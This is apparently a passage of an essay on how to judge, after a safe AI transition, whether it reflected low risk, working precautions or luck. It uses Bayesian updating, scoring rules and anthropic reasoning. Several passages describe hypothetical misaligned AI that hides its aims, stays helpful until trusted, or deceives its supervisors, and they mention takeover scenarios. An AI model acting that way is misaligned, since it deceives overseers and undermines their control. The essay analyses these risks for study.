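# Judging after the fact whether a safe AI transition reflected low risk or good luck

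## Three explanations of a safe outcome

In a safe transition, AI systems far more capable than people arrive without causing a catastrophe. If that happens, people will disagree about why. Some will say the warnings were wrong, others that precautions worked, and others that everyone was lucky.

Part of this argument has already begun. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", using "doomer" for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He argued that the most extreme prediction, of a superintelligence spiralling out of human control, had not come true (Fortune, 2025). He also hedged, adding that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). The systems of 2025 fell well short of the ones that worried people most. His claim will be harder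 to judge if someone repeats it years later, when far more capable systems are in use everywhere and everyone is still alive.

### What a catastrophe would be

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The fear is that misaligned systems, once capable enough, will take control away from people or kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five routes to the death of all or almost all humans, sorted by who intends the killing. In four of them, it is a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself, and in the fifth no one intends it. An older essay, *What failure looks like*, describes a slow catastrophe and a sudden one. In the slow one, machine learning makes people ever better at getting whatever they can measure, at the expense of what they cannot. In the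 sudden one, training favours patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, until these patterns dominate a system and it breaks down.

Developers train an AI by rewarding the behaviour they like, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, and hope that it has learned what they meant. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, likens the result to a second advanced species, the first besides humans that could transform the world. He adds that good behaviour might not be reassuring, because the best strategy for an AI with hidden aims could be to stay helpful and harmless until people have put it in charge of nearly everything.

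Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about the danger for longer than most, holds that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, by contrast, argues that today's ordinary training methods could plausibly suffice. An AI that learned to follow instructions while it had little power might keep following them after developers give it a great deal of it.

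### Low risk, effective precaution and luck

A woman drives home from a party on a January night, although a friend has warned her about ice. The next morning her car is in the drive, undamaged. Perhaps the temperature never fell below freezing and the road was only wet. Perhaps there was ice, but she had fitted winter tyres and drove slowly. Or perhaps there was ice, her tyres were worn, and she drove at her usual speed but got home safely by luck. A neighbour who sees only the undamaged car can't tell which of these happened.

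Two probabilities separate these histories. The untreated risk is the probability of catastrophe had nobody taken special precautions. The residual risk is the probability of catastrophe given the precautions that people did take. With invented numbers for the drive:

| Explanation | What happened | Untreated risk | Residual risk | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Wet road, no ice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Car unharmed |
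| Effective precaution | Ice, winter tyres, low speed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 | Car unharmed |
| Luck | Ice, worn tyres, usual speed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | Car unharmed |

The low-risk explanation is that the AI transition would have carried little risk even without precautions, so they hardly mattered. The effective-precaution explanation is that the risk would have been large without precautions, but they made it small. The luck explanation is that the risk was still large after any precautions, but the catastrophe did not happen.

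Real cases will often fall in between. If precautions cut the risk from 50% to 20%, they deserve a good deal of credit, but the world was still fairly lucky. Precautions can also backfire, leaving the residual risk higher than the untreated risk. Another difficulty is deciding which precautions count as "special". AI companies test their products partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and would do some of this testing even if no one were worried about extinction. Someone who treats such testing as ordinary business will estimate a lower untreated risk than someone who counts it as a precaution. The two may then disagree about whether the risk was low or the precautions worked, even though they agree about every event.

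People can also easily mistake a description of the safe outcome for an explanation of it. Svarc, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, discusses "survival stories", accounts of how humanity might survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI. In the alignment story, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. This story fits every row of the table, because the goals could be benign for any of three reasons. Ordinary training might tend to produce benign goals, researchers might have worked hard to make them benign, or a process that could easily have produced harmful goals might have happened not to.

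### Two senses of "there was a risk"

Suppose the road was only wet, but the driver could not have known that. It was dark, the radio had forecast ice, and her tyres were worn. Did she run a risk?

In one sense she did not run a risk, because if she repeated the drive a thousand times in the same weather, she would get home practically every time. Risk in this sense is a matter of chance, meaning that the same process could have ended badly if it were run again. In another sense she did run a risk, because given everything she knew, there was a fair probability of ice. Risk in this second sense is a matter of ignorance, where the problem was easy all along but nobody had good grounds to think so.

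A little arithmetic shows how the two come apart. Suppose that well-informed people, before the transition, give a 30% probability to alignment being hard. Suppose that if it is hard, catastrophe follows with probability 90% in spite of the precautions taken, and that if it is easy the figure is 1%. The risk on the evidence is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.277,

or about 28%. Yet in neither case does the process itself have a 28% chance of ending badly. If alignment is easy, one run in a hundred does. So if the transition goes well and researchers later establish that alignment was easy, one person can truthfully say that humanity was never in much danger, and another can truthfully say that the developers took a gamble of more than one in four with everybody's lives. The world was lucky in the kind of problem it faced, and needed hardly any luck in how events then fell out. This is how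 a safe transition can be lucky in the sense of ignorance and not in the sense of chance.

This sort of ignorance fairly describes the present. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* surveys informed opinion and concludes that "we collectively don't know how hard alignment is". Other existential risks raise the same problem. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel notes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable, on first hearing of such a risk, to give about a 10% chance to the hypothesis that it leads to existential disaster by default. If that 10% is well judged, about nine in ten of these hypotheses will turn out to be false, and the people who worried about them will have been wrong about the world without having reasoned badly.

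Judging luck in the sense of chance requires deciding what stays fixed when the process runs again. The drive presumably ends the same way if every detail of the night stays the same, but it may not if only the weather and the tyres do and the oncoming traffic varies. For AI the choice is less obvious. One participant in an online discussion of alignment counted it as a lucky break that language models, the closest thing so far to general intelligence, were not particularly inclined to pursue goals of their own. If some other technique could easily have come first, that was luck in the sense of chance. But if the available data and hardware made language models almost inevitable, almost every rerun would begin with them, and the apparent luck was only something nobody had foreseen. Tests on the finished models would not settle this, because it is a question about the history of technology.

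### Karnofsky's "success without dignity"

Karnofsky's 2023 argument for "success without dignity" is the most direct case that the world could come through the AI transition safely without deserving to. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who thought humanity's prospects so poor that he proposed aiming to "die with dignity". Karnofsky imagined a future with very little dignity, in which the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grow and discover nothing very surprising. Even then, he gave the world a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

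He began by arguing that the burden of proof falls on anyone who calls takeover certain, because takeover is a fairly specific event and his pessimistic assumptions leave most of the future open. This challenges someone who is sure of doom, but it falls far short of showing that things will probably be fine. He then sketched a two-stage route to that conclusion.

The first stage concerns AI of roughly human ability. Training becomes dangerous where a system can score better by deceiving its supervisors than by doing what they want. But a model that has learned from a vast body of human writing may already have a good concept of what a supervisor would want, and modest reinforcement (rewarding some outputs over others) might be enough to make it aim for that. Karnofsky added some simple measures: AI "watchdogs" that earn reward for well-founded accusations against other AIs, adversarial testing,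 and perhaps training on a model's internal states. He thought that alignment at this level might be trivial or fiendishly hard. He was reasoning from 2023 models, which had gone through very little reinforcement learning, and guessed that the situation would get worse.

In the second stage, safe systems exist, and the danger is that somebody builds more powerful, less safe ones. But by then, large numbers of well-behaved AIs can work on the problem. They might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems improve, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict controls, or become so good at repairing software that defenders can contain even very capable attackers. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued in 2025 that a few months with such systems could yield "millions of person-years" of work.

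Karnofsky considered three reasons to think all this hopeless. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has useful, safe systems. Ambitious, misaligned aims might come almost automatically with human-level ability. Or a few misaligned AIs might be able to cause disaster even if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered them. He thought each of these less than 50% likely, but the combined risk is larger than that may suggest. If each had a probability of 40%, and they were independent, the chance that none of them held would be 0.6³, or about 22%, which is still above his 10%.

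Karnofsky's argument rests on the view that success usually looks messy from close up. He pointed to the eradication of smallpox and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside tests since 1945 as achievements that would have looked that way. Flawed protection may still work, as when a bednet full of holes keeps someone from catching malaria. By 2025 he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, yet put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stayed reckless. He is not a disinterested witness, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and the couple have a large financial stake in it.

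A safe transition by this route would offer some support for all three explanations. Alignment that proves easy at human level looks like low risk, the watchdogs and the testing are precautions, and a residual risk near one half makes the outcome lucky by definition.

One reader objected to the word "luck" because it makes it sound as if things would be fine by default unless a catastrophe happened. The reader saw no such default, arguing that social media companies had made comparatively few efforts to prevent their products from harming society, that the food industry had done no better with obesity, and that people have never had much control over where technology takes them. The reader thought that something unusually good has to happen for AI to go well, and that expecting this from luck alone was far-fetched. The same reader agreed that the burden of proof lay with those who are certain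 of doom, and thought that arguments about defaults mattered much less than arguments about how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves.

That last point seems right, and the word "luck" can mislead in either direction. This reader took Karnofsky's phrase to describe a world that is safe unless something goes wrong, whereas telling the driver "you were lucky" suggests that a crash was the normal result. Defining luck by the size of the residual risk removes the hidden assumption about which outcome is normal. But somebody must then estimate that risk, and one safe arrival does not show how large it was.

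### What depends on the verdict

People are poor at this sort of estimate once they know the outcome, and they go wrong in several ways. Outcome bias is rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the decider could not have known the result. Hindsight bias is believing, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In the preparedness paradox, successful precautions limit the harm, and people then take the small harm as evidence that the precautions were unnecessary. Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions only from cases that made it through a selection, as if they were typical. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, as when a car slides across the centre line and nothing is coming.

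People have had similar disputes about Y2K, the fault in computer dates that programmers spent the late 1990s repairing, and about the close calls of the nuclear age. The political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that experts inflate threats, makes the same argument about AI warnings.

Whether to keep the precautions and whom to trust next time both depend on which explanation is correct. If the risk was small even without the precautions, it makes sense to drop them. If the precautions kept people safe, dropping them would be a bad mistake. If the world was merely lucky, they need strengthening, especially since more powerful systems built in other ways may follow the first generation of safe ones. The decision about precautions doesn't settle whom to trust. If alignment was easy but nobody could have known it, some of the precautions can be dropped now that people know better,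 but those who called for them judged the evidence correctly, and those who dismissed the danger were right by accident.

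## How much one safe outcome can show

Suppose that before the transition one forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%, and that the transition is then safe. The forecaster who said 1% has come out ahead. Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, gives the size of the lead. In its odds form the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

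The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A safe outcome had a probability of 0.99 on the 1% view and 0.90 on the 10% view, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. An onlooker who started out thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right, at odds of 1 to 1, should finish at odds of 1.1 to 1, which gives the 1% view a probability of about 52%.

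Against gloomier rivals the 1% view gains more:

| Rival forecast | Probability of safety on that forecast | Likelihood ratio in favour of the 1% view | Probability of the 1% view, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 99% |

So a safe outcome counts heavily only against near-certain doom. Anyone who said 10% was also expecting people to survive, and can't lose much when they do. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, favouring the 10% view over the 1% view by 10 to 1, though after an extinction there would be nobody left to do the sum. (Some philosophers deny that survivors may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence. The sums here assume that they may.)

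Many of the best-known estimates of AI risk are low enough that a safe outcome would be only weak evidence against them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10% to 20% for Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% for Elon Musk, and 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who was speaking of things going "really, really badly". According to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% in March 2026 for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 points of that. These people were not all forecasting the same event. But if 3% and 25% were rival forecasts of one event, its failure to happen would favour the lower figure by only 1.3 to 1. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right would become 56% confident in the lower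 one.

At the other extreme is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. If someone builds superhuman AI and everyone survives, that will be very strong evidence against the claim in the title.

### The three explanations after a safe outcome

Bayes' rule also works for more than two hypotheses. Multiply the prior probability of each one by the probability of safety under it, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%. Suppose an onlooker gives one third each to low risk, effective precaution and luck. With invented chances of safety:

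| Explanation | Before | Chance of safety | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 33% | 0.99 | 42% |
| Effective precaution | 33% | 0.94 | 40% |
| Luck | 33% | 0.40 | 17% |

The safe outcome roughly halves the probability of luck, to about one in six. That probability would fall to 5% if the residual risk had been 90% instead of 60%, because a safe outcome is stronger evidence against near-certain doom. Low risk and effective precaution end up almost equally probable, because both made safety very likely. The ratio between them is only 1.05 to 1, and it gets closer to 1 as the precautions improve. If the precautions had cut the residual risk to 1%, the safe outcome would not favour low risk over effective precaution.

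A safe outcome is therefore weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. The risk without precautions was large under both effective precaution and luck, which together had a starting probability of 67%. The safe outcome lowers that by about nine points, to about 58%, so the onlooker should still think it more likely than not that the risk without precautions was large.

People will start from different probabilities, not equal thirds. A sceptic who began with 80% on low risk, 15% on effective precaution and 5% on luck would end with 83%, 15% and 2%. A worried colleague who began with 10%, 30% and 60% would end with 16%, 45% and 39%. The gap between them on low risk would shrink only from 70 points to 67, even though neither made an arithmetic mistake. They would still disagree for the reasons they had at the start, which are mostly judgement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*,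 points out that experts are giving their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence.

### What the forecaster can learn

A safe outcome may say little about who forecast best and still teach a forecaster a lot. Take someone who holds the earlier estimate of about 28%, which came from a 30% chance that alignment is hard, with a risk of 90% if it is and 1% if it isn't. After a safe transition, the probability that alignment was hard falls from 30% to about 4%:

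(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.03 / 0.723 ≈ 0.04.

If the world had to go through the same transition again, she should put the risk at under 5%. Another forecaster also said 28%, but he was sure that the process itself fails 28 times in 100. He learns nothing about the process from the safe outcome, so he should say 28% again. The safe outcome favors the 1% forecaster over each of them by the same ratio, about 1.4 to 1.

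Forecasts of doom often express ignorance. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A researcher who means it that way should cut the estimate sharply if the technology arrives and behaves well, or else explain why not, for example because the next systems will work differently. Asking forecasters now what they mean by 10% would help, since after the event they will be tempted to choose whichever meaning suits them.

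### Mueller's "90 percent right"

In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

John Mueller thought such numbers suspiciously convenient. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) wrote that if people are still here in ten years, the alarmists will be "free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right". He contrasted them with Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller thinks Morgenthau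 lost his credibility over the years because he had been so certain, and that today's alarmists have been more "cagey".

He is right that the outcome can count against some forecasts more than others. If Morgenthau's declaration amounts to a 99% chance of war, the absence of war counts against him by 99 to 1 relative to a rival who said 1%. Against the same rival, someone who said 10% loses by only 1.1 to 1. But that person also claimed much less, and saying 10% is hardly a trick if they believe it.

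Mueller imagines an alarmist who put the risk at 10% boasting, after a safe outcome, that he was 90 percent right. The boast would be silly, because by the same measure someone who put the risk at 1% was 99 percent right. The alarmist could fairly say that survival was 1.8 times as likely under his forecast as under a 50% forecast, but slightly less likely than under a more optimistic one. Survival would be weak evidence for Mueller's view too. Even if he had put the risk at one in a million, ten safe years would be only 1.11 times as likely under his forecast as under the 10% forecast.

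Mueller's list of earlier alarms is a better argument. H.G. Wells announced that the end of everything we call life was near. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought it was already clear that the Second World War would not be the climax of a series of ever more intense wars. If AI warnings belong with these, the long run of failed warnings is a reason to start with a low probability, before considering any evidence about AI. The list doesn't show how low, because Mueller picked failed warnings and did not count the ones that came true. He includes a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. That war came and was catastrophic, although European civilisation survived.

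The main weakness in Hubinger's estimate of ">10%" is that it covers both 11% and 95%. Compared with a rival's estimate of 1%, a safe decade would count against 11% by 1.1 to 1 and against 95% by about 20 to 1, so nobody can tell how much it counts against Hubinger's view until he gives a specific number. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate has the same problem. In May 2022 he added a note to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), raising his probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to ">10%". He had given numbers because he thought them better than phrases like "significant risk". They are better, but leaving the range open loses some of the precision.

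Hubinger's estimate has a lower bound and a deadline, so Axios was too harsh on him when it called the Anthropic warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". But the deadline could pass without testing his fear. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried that AI may soon be able to improve itself. If progress stalls and no such system exists by 2036, everyone will have survived the decade without a transition having taken place.

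### Scoring a forecast of one event

People who run forecasting contests usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the forecast probability, and square the result. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For forecasts of an AI catastrophe the scores come out as follows, with the last column showing the average score over many cases if the true risk is 10%:

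| Forecast | Score if safe | Score if catastrophe | Average if the true risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0981 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.8821 |

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which, as *U-Calibration* (2023) explains, means that it gives forecasters an incentive to state what they believe. In the last column, the forecaster who says 10% has the best average when the true risk is 10%. But this advantage is only reliable over many cases. Any single case has a 90% chance of ending safely, and then the forecaster who said 1% gets a better score than the one who said 10%, despite estimating the risk less accurately.

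The other common standard is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can apply this standard to one event, because the event happens either 0% or 100% of the time, and any forecast in between fails to match that frequency even if it gave the correct probability.

The 2016 US presidential election is a useful comparison because the unlikely outcome happened. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on the morning of the vote, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the New York Times 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Her defeat was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's, whereas a victory would have been only 1.4 times as likely under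 Princeton's forecast as under FiveThirtyEight's. Even the defeat could not show that 72% was correct, because any lower figure would have fitted the result better. Elections at least recur, but Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that they are too rare to support claims of forecasting skill.

Investors routinely put probabilities on unique events, though some people conclude that doing so makes no sense. *how do we make uncertainty usable* points out that a company's share price partly reflects its chance of going bankrupt, even though the company can't go bankrupt repeatedly to provide a frequency. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in the blog post *Allegedly Unique Events*, answers the objection more directly by collecting hundreds of events that clever people call unique and checking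 the forecasts as a set. The best forecasters are fairly well calibrated, and stay so over time. Much of the evidence comes from tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, in which Tetlock's Good Judgment Project gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

A forecaster's record on other questions may not help us decide whether to trust their estimate of AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them experts on particular threats and others "superforecasters" with outstanding records, about dangers to humanity by 2100 and about nearer events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then with their estimates of the long-term risks, and reports correlations close to zero.

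That result rests on only 38 questions, and more will resolve in 2030, so it does not show that track records are useless. But forecasting skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general, a question on which no forecast has yet resolved. The Brier score also puts too much weight on questions about common events, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If a disaster has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 0% has an average score of 0.0100, against 0.0099 for one who says 1%. Years of good scores may therefore hide a habit of ignoring small risks, which is the most important habit to detect in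 someone forecasting catastrophes.

Forecasts about AI progress can distinguish between forecasters better than the final outcome does. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the subject experts 8.6%. This favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1, whereas a safe transition would favour a 1% forecast of catastrophe over a 50% one by only about 2 to 1. But forecasters who are right about how fast AI improves may still be wrong about whether it kills people.

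### Many safe outcomes

Likelihood ratios multiply when outcomes are independent, so weak evidence can accumulate. If the alternatives are a 10% risk per trial and no risk, each safe trial favours "no risk" by 1.11 to 1. Ten safe trials favour it by 2.9 to 1, and 29 by slightly more than 20 to 1, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Smaller risks are harder to exclude, and reaching 20 to 1 against a 1% risk takes about 300 safe trials.

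Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, found a rule for estimating the risk of the next trial from the record alone. Assume at the outset that every level of risk between 0% and 100% is equally probable. Each safe trial multiplies the probability of a given level p by 1 − p, which cuts down the high levels much more than the low ones. Averaging over what is left after n safe trials gives

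chance of catastrophe on the next trial = 1/(n + 2).

After n safe trials, the estimated risk is 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/3 after one trial, 1/12 after ten and 1/31 after 29. Most of the one-in-three risk after a single safe transition comes from the starting assumption, which puts the risk at one half before any trials. Someone who starts at 10%, with the confidence that one failure in ten earlier trials might give, would use 1/(n + 10) instead. Their estimate would fall from 10% to 9% after one safe trial and to under 3% after 29.

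It is hard to say what counts as a trial for AI. Companies have released many models without catastrophe, but models that share methods and training data tend to be safe or unsafe together, so thirty releases may be worth only a few independent trials. Safe releases under easy conditions also don't show that models would be safe under harder ones.

### When the risk rises with capability

Scott Alexander took up this last problem in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a late 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. As he tells it, they said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, then about models trained with 10^24, and each time the models were safe. Now the advocates were worrying about 10^25, and the opponents thought everyone should know by now not to listen.

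Alexander compares this to a patient who tries an experimental drug against his doctor's advice. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor says the same about 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1000 mg and dies. The doctor never made a failed prediction, because he only said each time that the dose might be dangerous.

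When a feared event doesn't happen, how much trust the person who warned of it should lose depends on the probability he gave. Alexander's example is the fear that Putin would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine new kinds of arms. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of this for each new weapon and another gives 0%. Someone who began with even odds should, after three deliveries and no nuclear strike, give the first theory 48.5% and the second 51.5%. Alexander contrasts this with "Penny Panic", who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Suppose she puts the chance at 90% each time, and a listener who thought it negligible has moved halfway to her view, to 45%. After three Republican terms in which democracy survives, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%.

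Penny's case also differs from the doctor's because the risk of a coup doesn't rise with each election, so every term without one tests the same risk. A drug becomes more dangerous as the dose goes up. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, and that people should start by assuming the risk will rise instead of sharply changing their estimate after each false alarm or safe release.

An invented example shows what a rising curve does to the arithmetic. Suppose that AI has ten steps of capability still to climb. An observer is 90% sure that catastrophe will strike at one of them, with each step equally likely, and gives 10% to there being no fatal step. Bayes' rule then gives:

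| Safe steps so far | Probability that a fatal step lies ahead | Risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 86% | 12% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 8 | 64% | 32% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 0% | none left |

Each safe step is evidence against her theory, as the opponents of SB 1047 would expect, but she is still right to fear the next step more than the last. If the risk were fixed but unknown, the estimated risk would fall with each safe step. Someone who started at 10% and used the 1/(n + 10) rule would estimate about 5% after nine safe steps, while she would estimate 47%.

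Her theory can be refuted because the list of steps has an end. Otherwise she could keep moving the fatal step higher, and it would be fair to ask how much capability she would have to see before she gave the theory up. Alexander argues that AI will eventually be dangerous because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. That seems right, but AI with those capabilities might still remain under human control, because defences and alignment methods may improve along with the systems. If each generation of safe AI helps to contain the next, as Karnofsky hoped, the risk might stay level or even fall, and the record of safe models would deserve more weight than Alexander gives it.

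That record can't show which curve is right while it covers only weak models, because weak models are probably safe on either curve. Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low, so he expected them to behave well. A completed safe transition would be much better evidence, because it would include the steps that he and others feared. But it would be weaker evidence about systems more powerful than those in the transition.

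## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

Anyone who studies an AI transition afterwards will find that people survived, whether the risk was one in a thousand or nine in ten, because a transition that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that survivors should not take much comfort from having survived. If they are right, applying Bayes' rule in the ordinary way favors the low-risk explanation too much. Someone who gave the luck explanation a one-in-three chance before the transition should then keep that estimate afterwards, instead of lowering it to about one in six.

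### The anthropic shadow

The dispute began with natural disasters. Scientists estimate how often giant asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt partly by counting old craters and layers of ash. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that these counts come out too low for the worst disasters, because a planet that has just suffered one has nobody left to do the counting. However common 100-kilometre asteroids were, nobody could find the crater of one that hit Earth in the last million years. They called this hidden part of history the anthropic shadow. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that the reasoner exists.)

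Their simplest model has two probabilities. P is the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Their example is a supereruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive. They set P at 0.5 per million years and Q at 0.1. Imagine 200 planets like Earth. A supereruption happens on 100 of them and kills everyone on 90 of those. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, and only 10 of them have a supereruption in their past. In general, the share of inhabited planets with a catastrophe on record is

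PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which here is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already used the same numbers and called the result a gross error in the risk estimates.

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody ever survives the catastrophe, no inhabited planet has such a catastrophe in its past, whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues wrote that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events of this kind.

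In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that Earth's survival for nearly four billion years is not evidence that doomsday catastrophes are rare. A typical region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years, they argued, and Earth might have been extremely lucky. Their concern was partly practical, because physicists had defended particle colliders by arguing that cosmic rays have produced fiercer collisions for billions of years without destroying anything.

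Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival, such as the fact that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole. Such evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill observers the moment they saw it. For that they used the date Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise on planets that formed much earlier than Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such events strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years. They added that the bound does not in general cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, which would include one caused by AI.

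### Fishing nets and centenarians

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the worry is mistaken. He says that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence.

He starts with a familiar analogy. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing from this about whether the pond contains small fish, because she could not have caught any. In the analogy, survivors are in the same position because they could not have observed a fatal disaster in their past. But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. She still could not have caught a small fish, but the big holes are good evidence that there are none. So the fact that she could not have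 caught a small fish does not alone determine what she can learn.

Survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical, works the same way. In Thomas's example, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. He learns little or nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were fairly unhealthy. But if he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all ten had reached 100, he would have excellent evidence for the diet.

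Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 20 reaches 100 if the diet is healthy and one in 100 if it is not. Each person David picked young who then reaches 100 favours the view that the diet is healthy by 5 to 1, and ten of them favour it by almost ten million to 1. If he instead went looking for ten centenarians, they would favour neither view, even if they were the same ten people. The only difference is how he chose them. A historian would repeat David's mistake by asking only the AI companies still in business after a safe transition whether taking risks had paid off.

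Humanity's position isn't exactly like either of David's samples, because nobody chose Earth from a list of surviving planets or a list of young ones. Thomas therefore works through his own case.

### From a coin to a supervolcano

In Thomas's Supervolcano case, one person lives in each generation. A supervolcano has an unknown chance P of erupting before each generation, and life has a known chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, the latest person in a long line, wants to estimate P by counting the eruptions in the geological record, none of which was fatal. Thomas says that if the line is long enough, Jack should become confident that P is close to the frequency he observes. Thomas reaches this conclusion by starting with a case about a coin and changing one thing at a time.

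Jacob flips a coin many times to find out how biased it is. If 40% of the flips land heads, he should think its chance of heads is close to 40%.

Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads. She stays silent all afternoon. Although silence is more likely with fewer heads, it tells Jacob nothing more about the coin, because he has already counted the heads. If there were three, the chance of silence is Q × Q × Q whatever the coin's bias, where Q is now the chance that she ignores a head.

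In a parallel case, eruptions replace heads, fatal eruptions replace barks, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars, studies the history of Earth. Her calculations are the same as Jacob's. The only difference is that eruptions affect how many people ever live. Thomas denies that this matters, because it would be odd if people had to work out how coin flips affect the world's population before they could reason about the coins.

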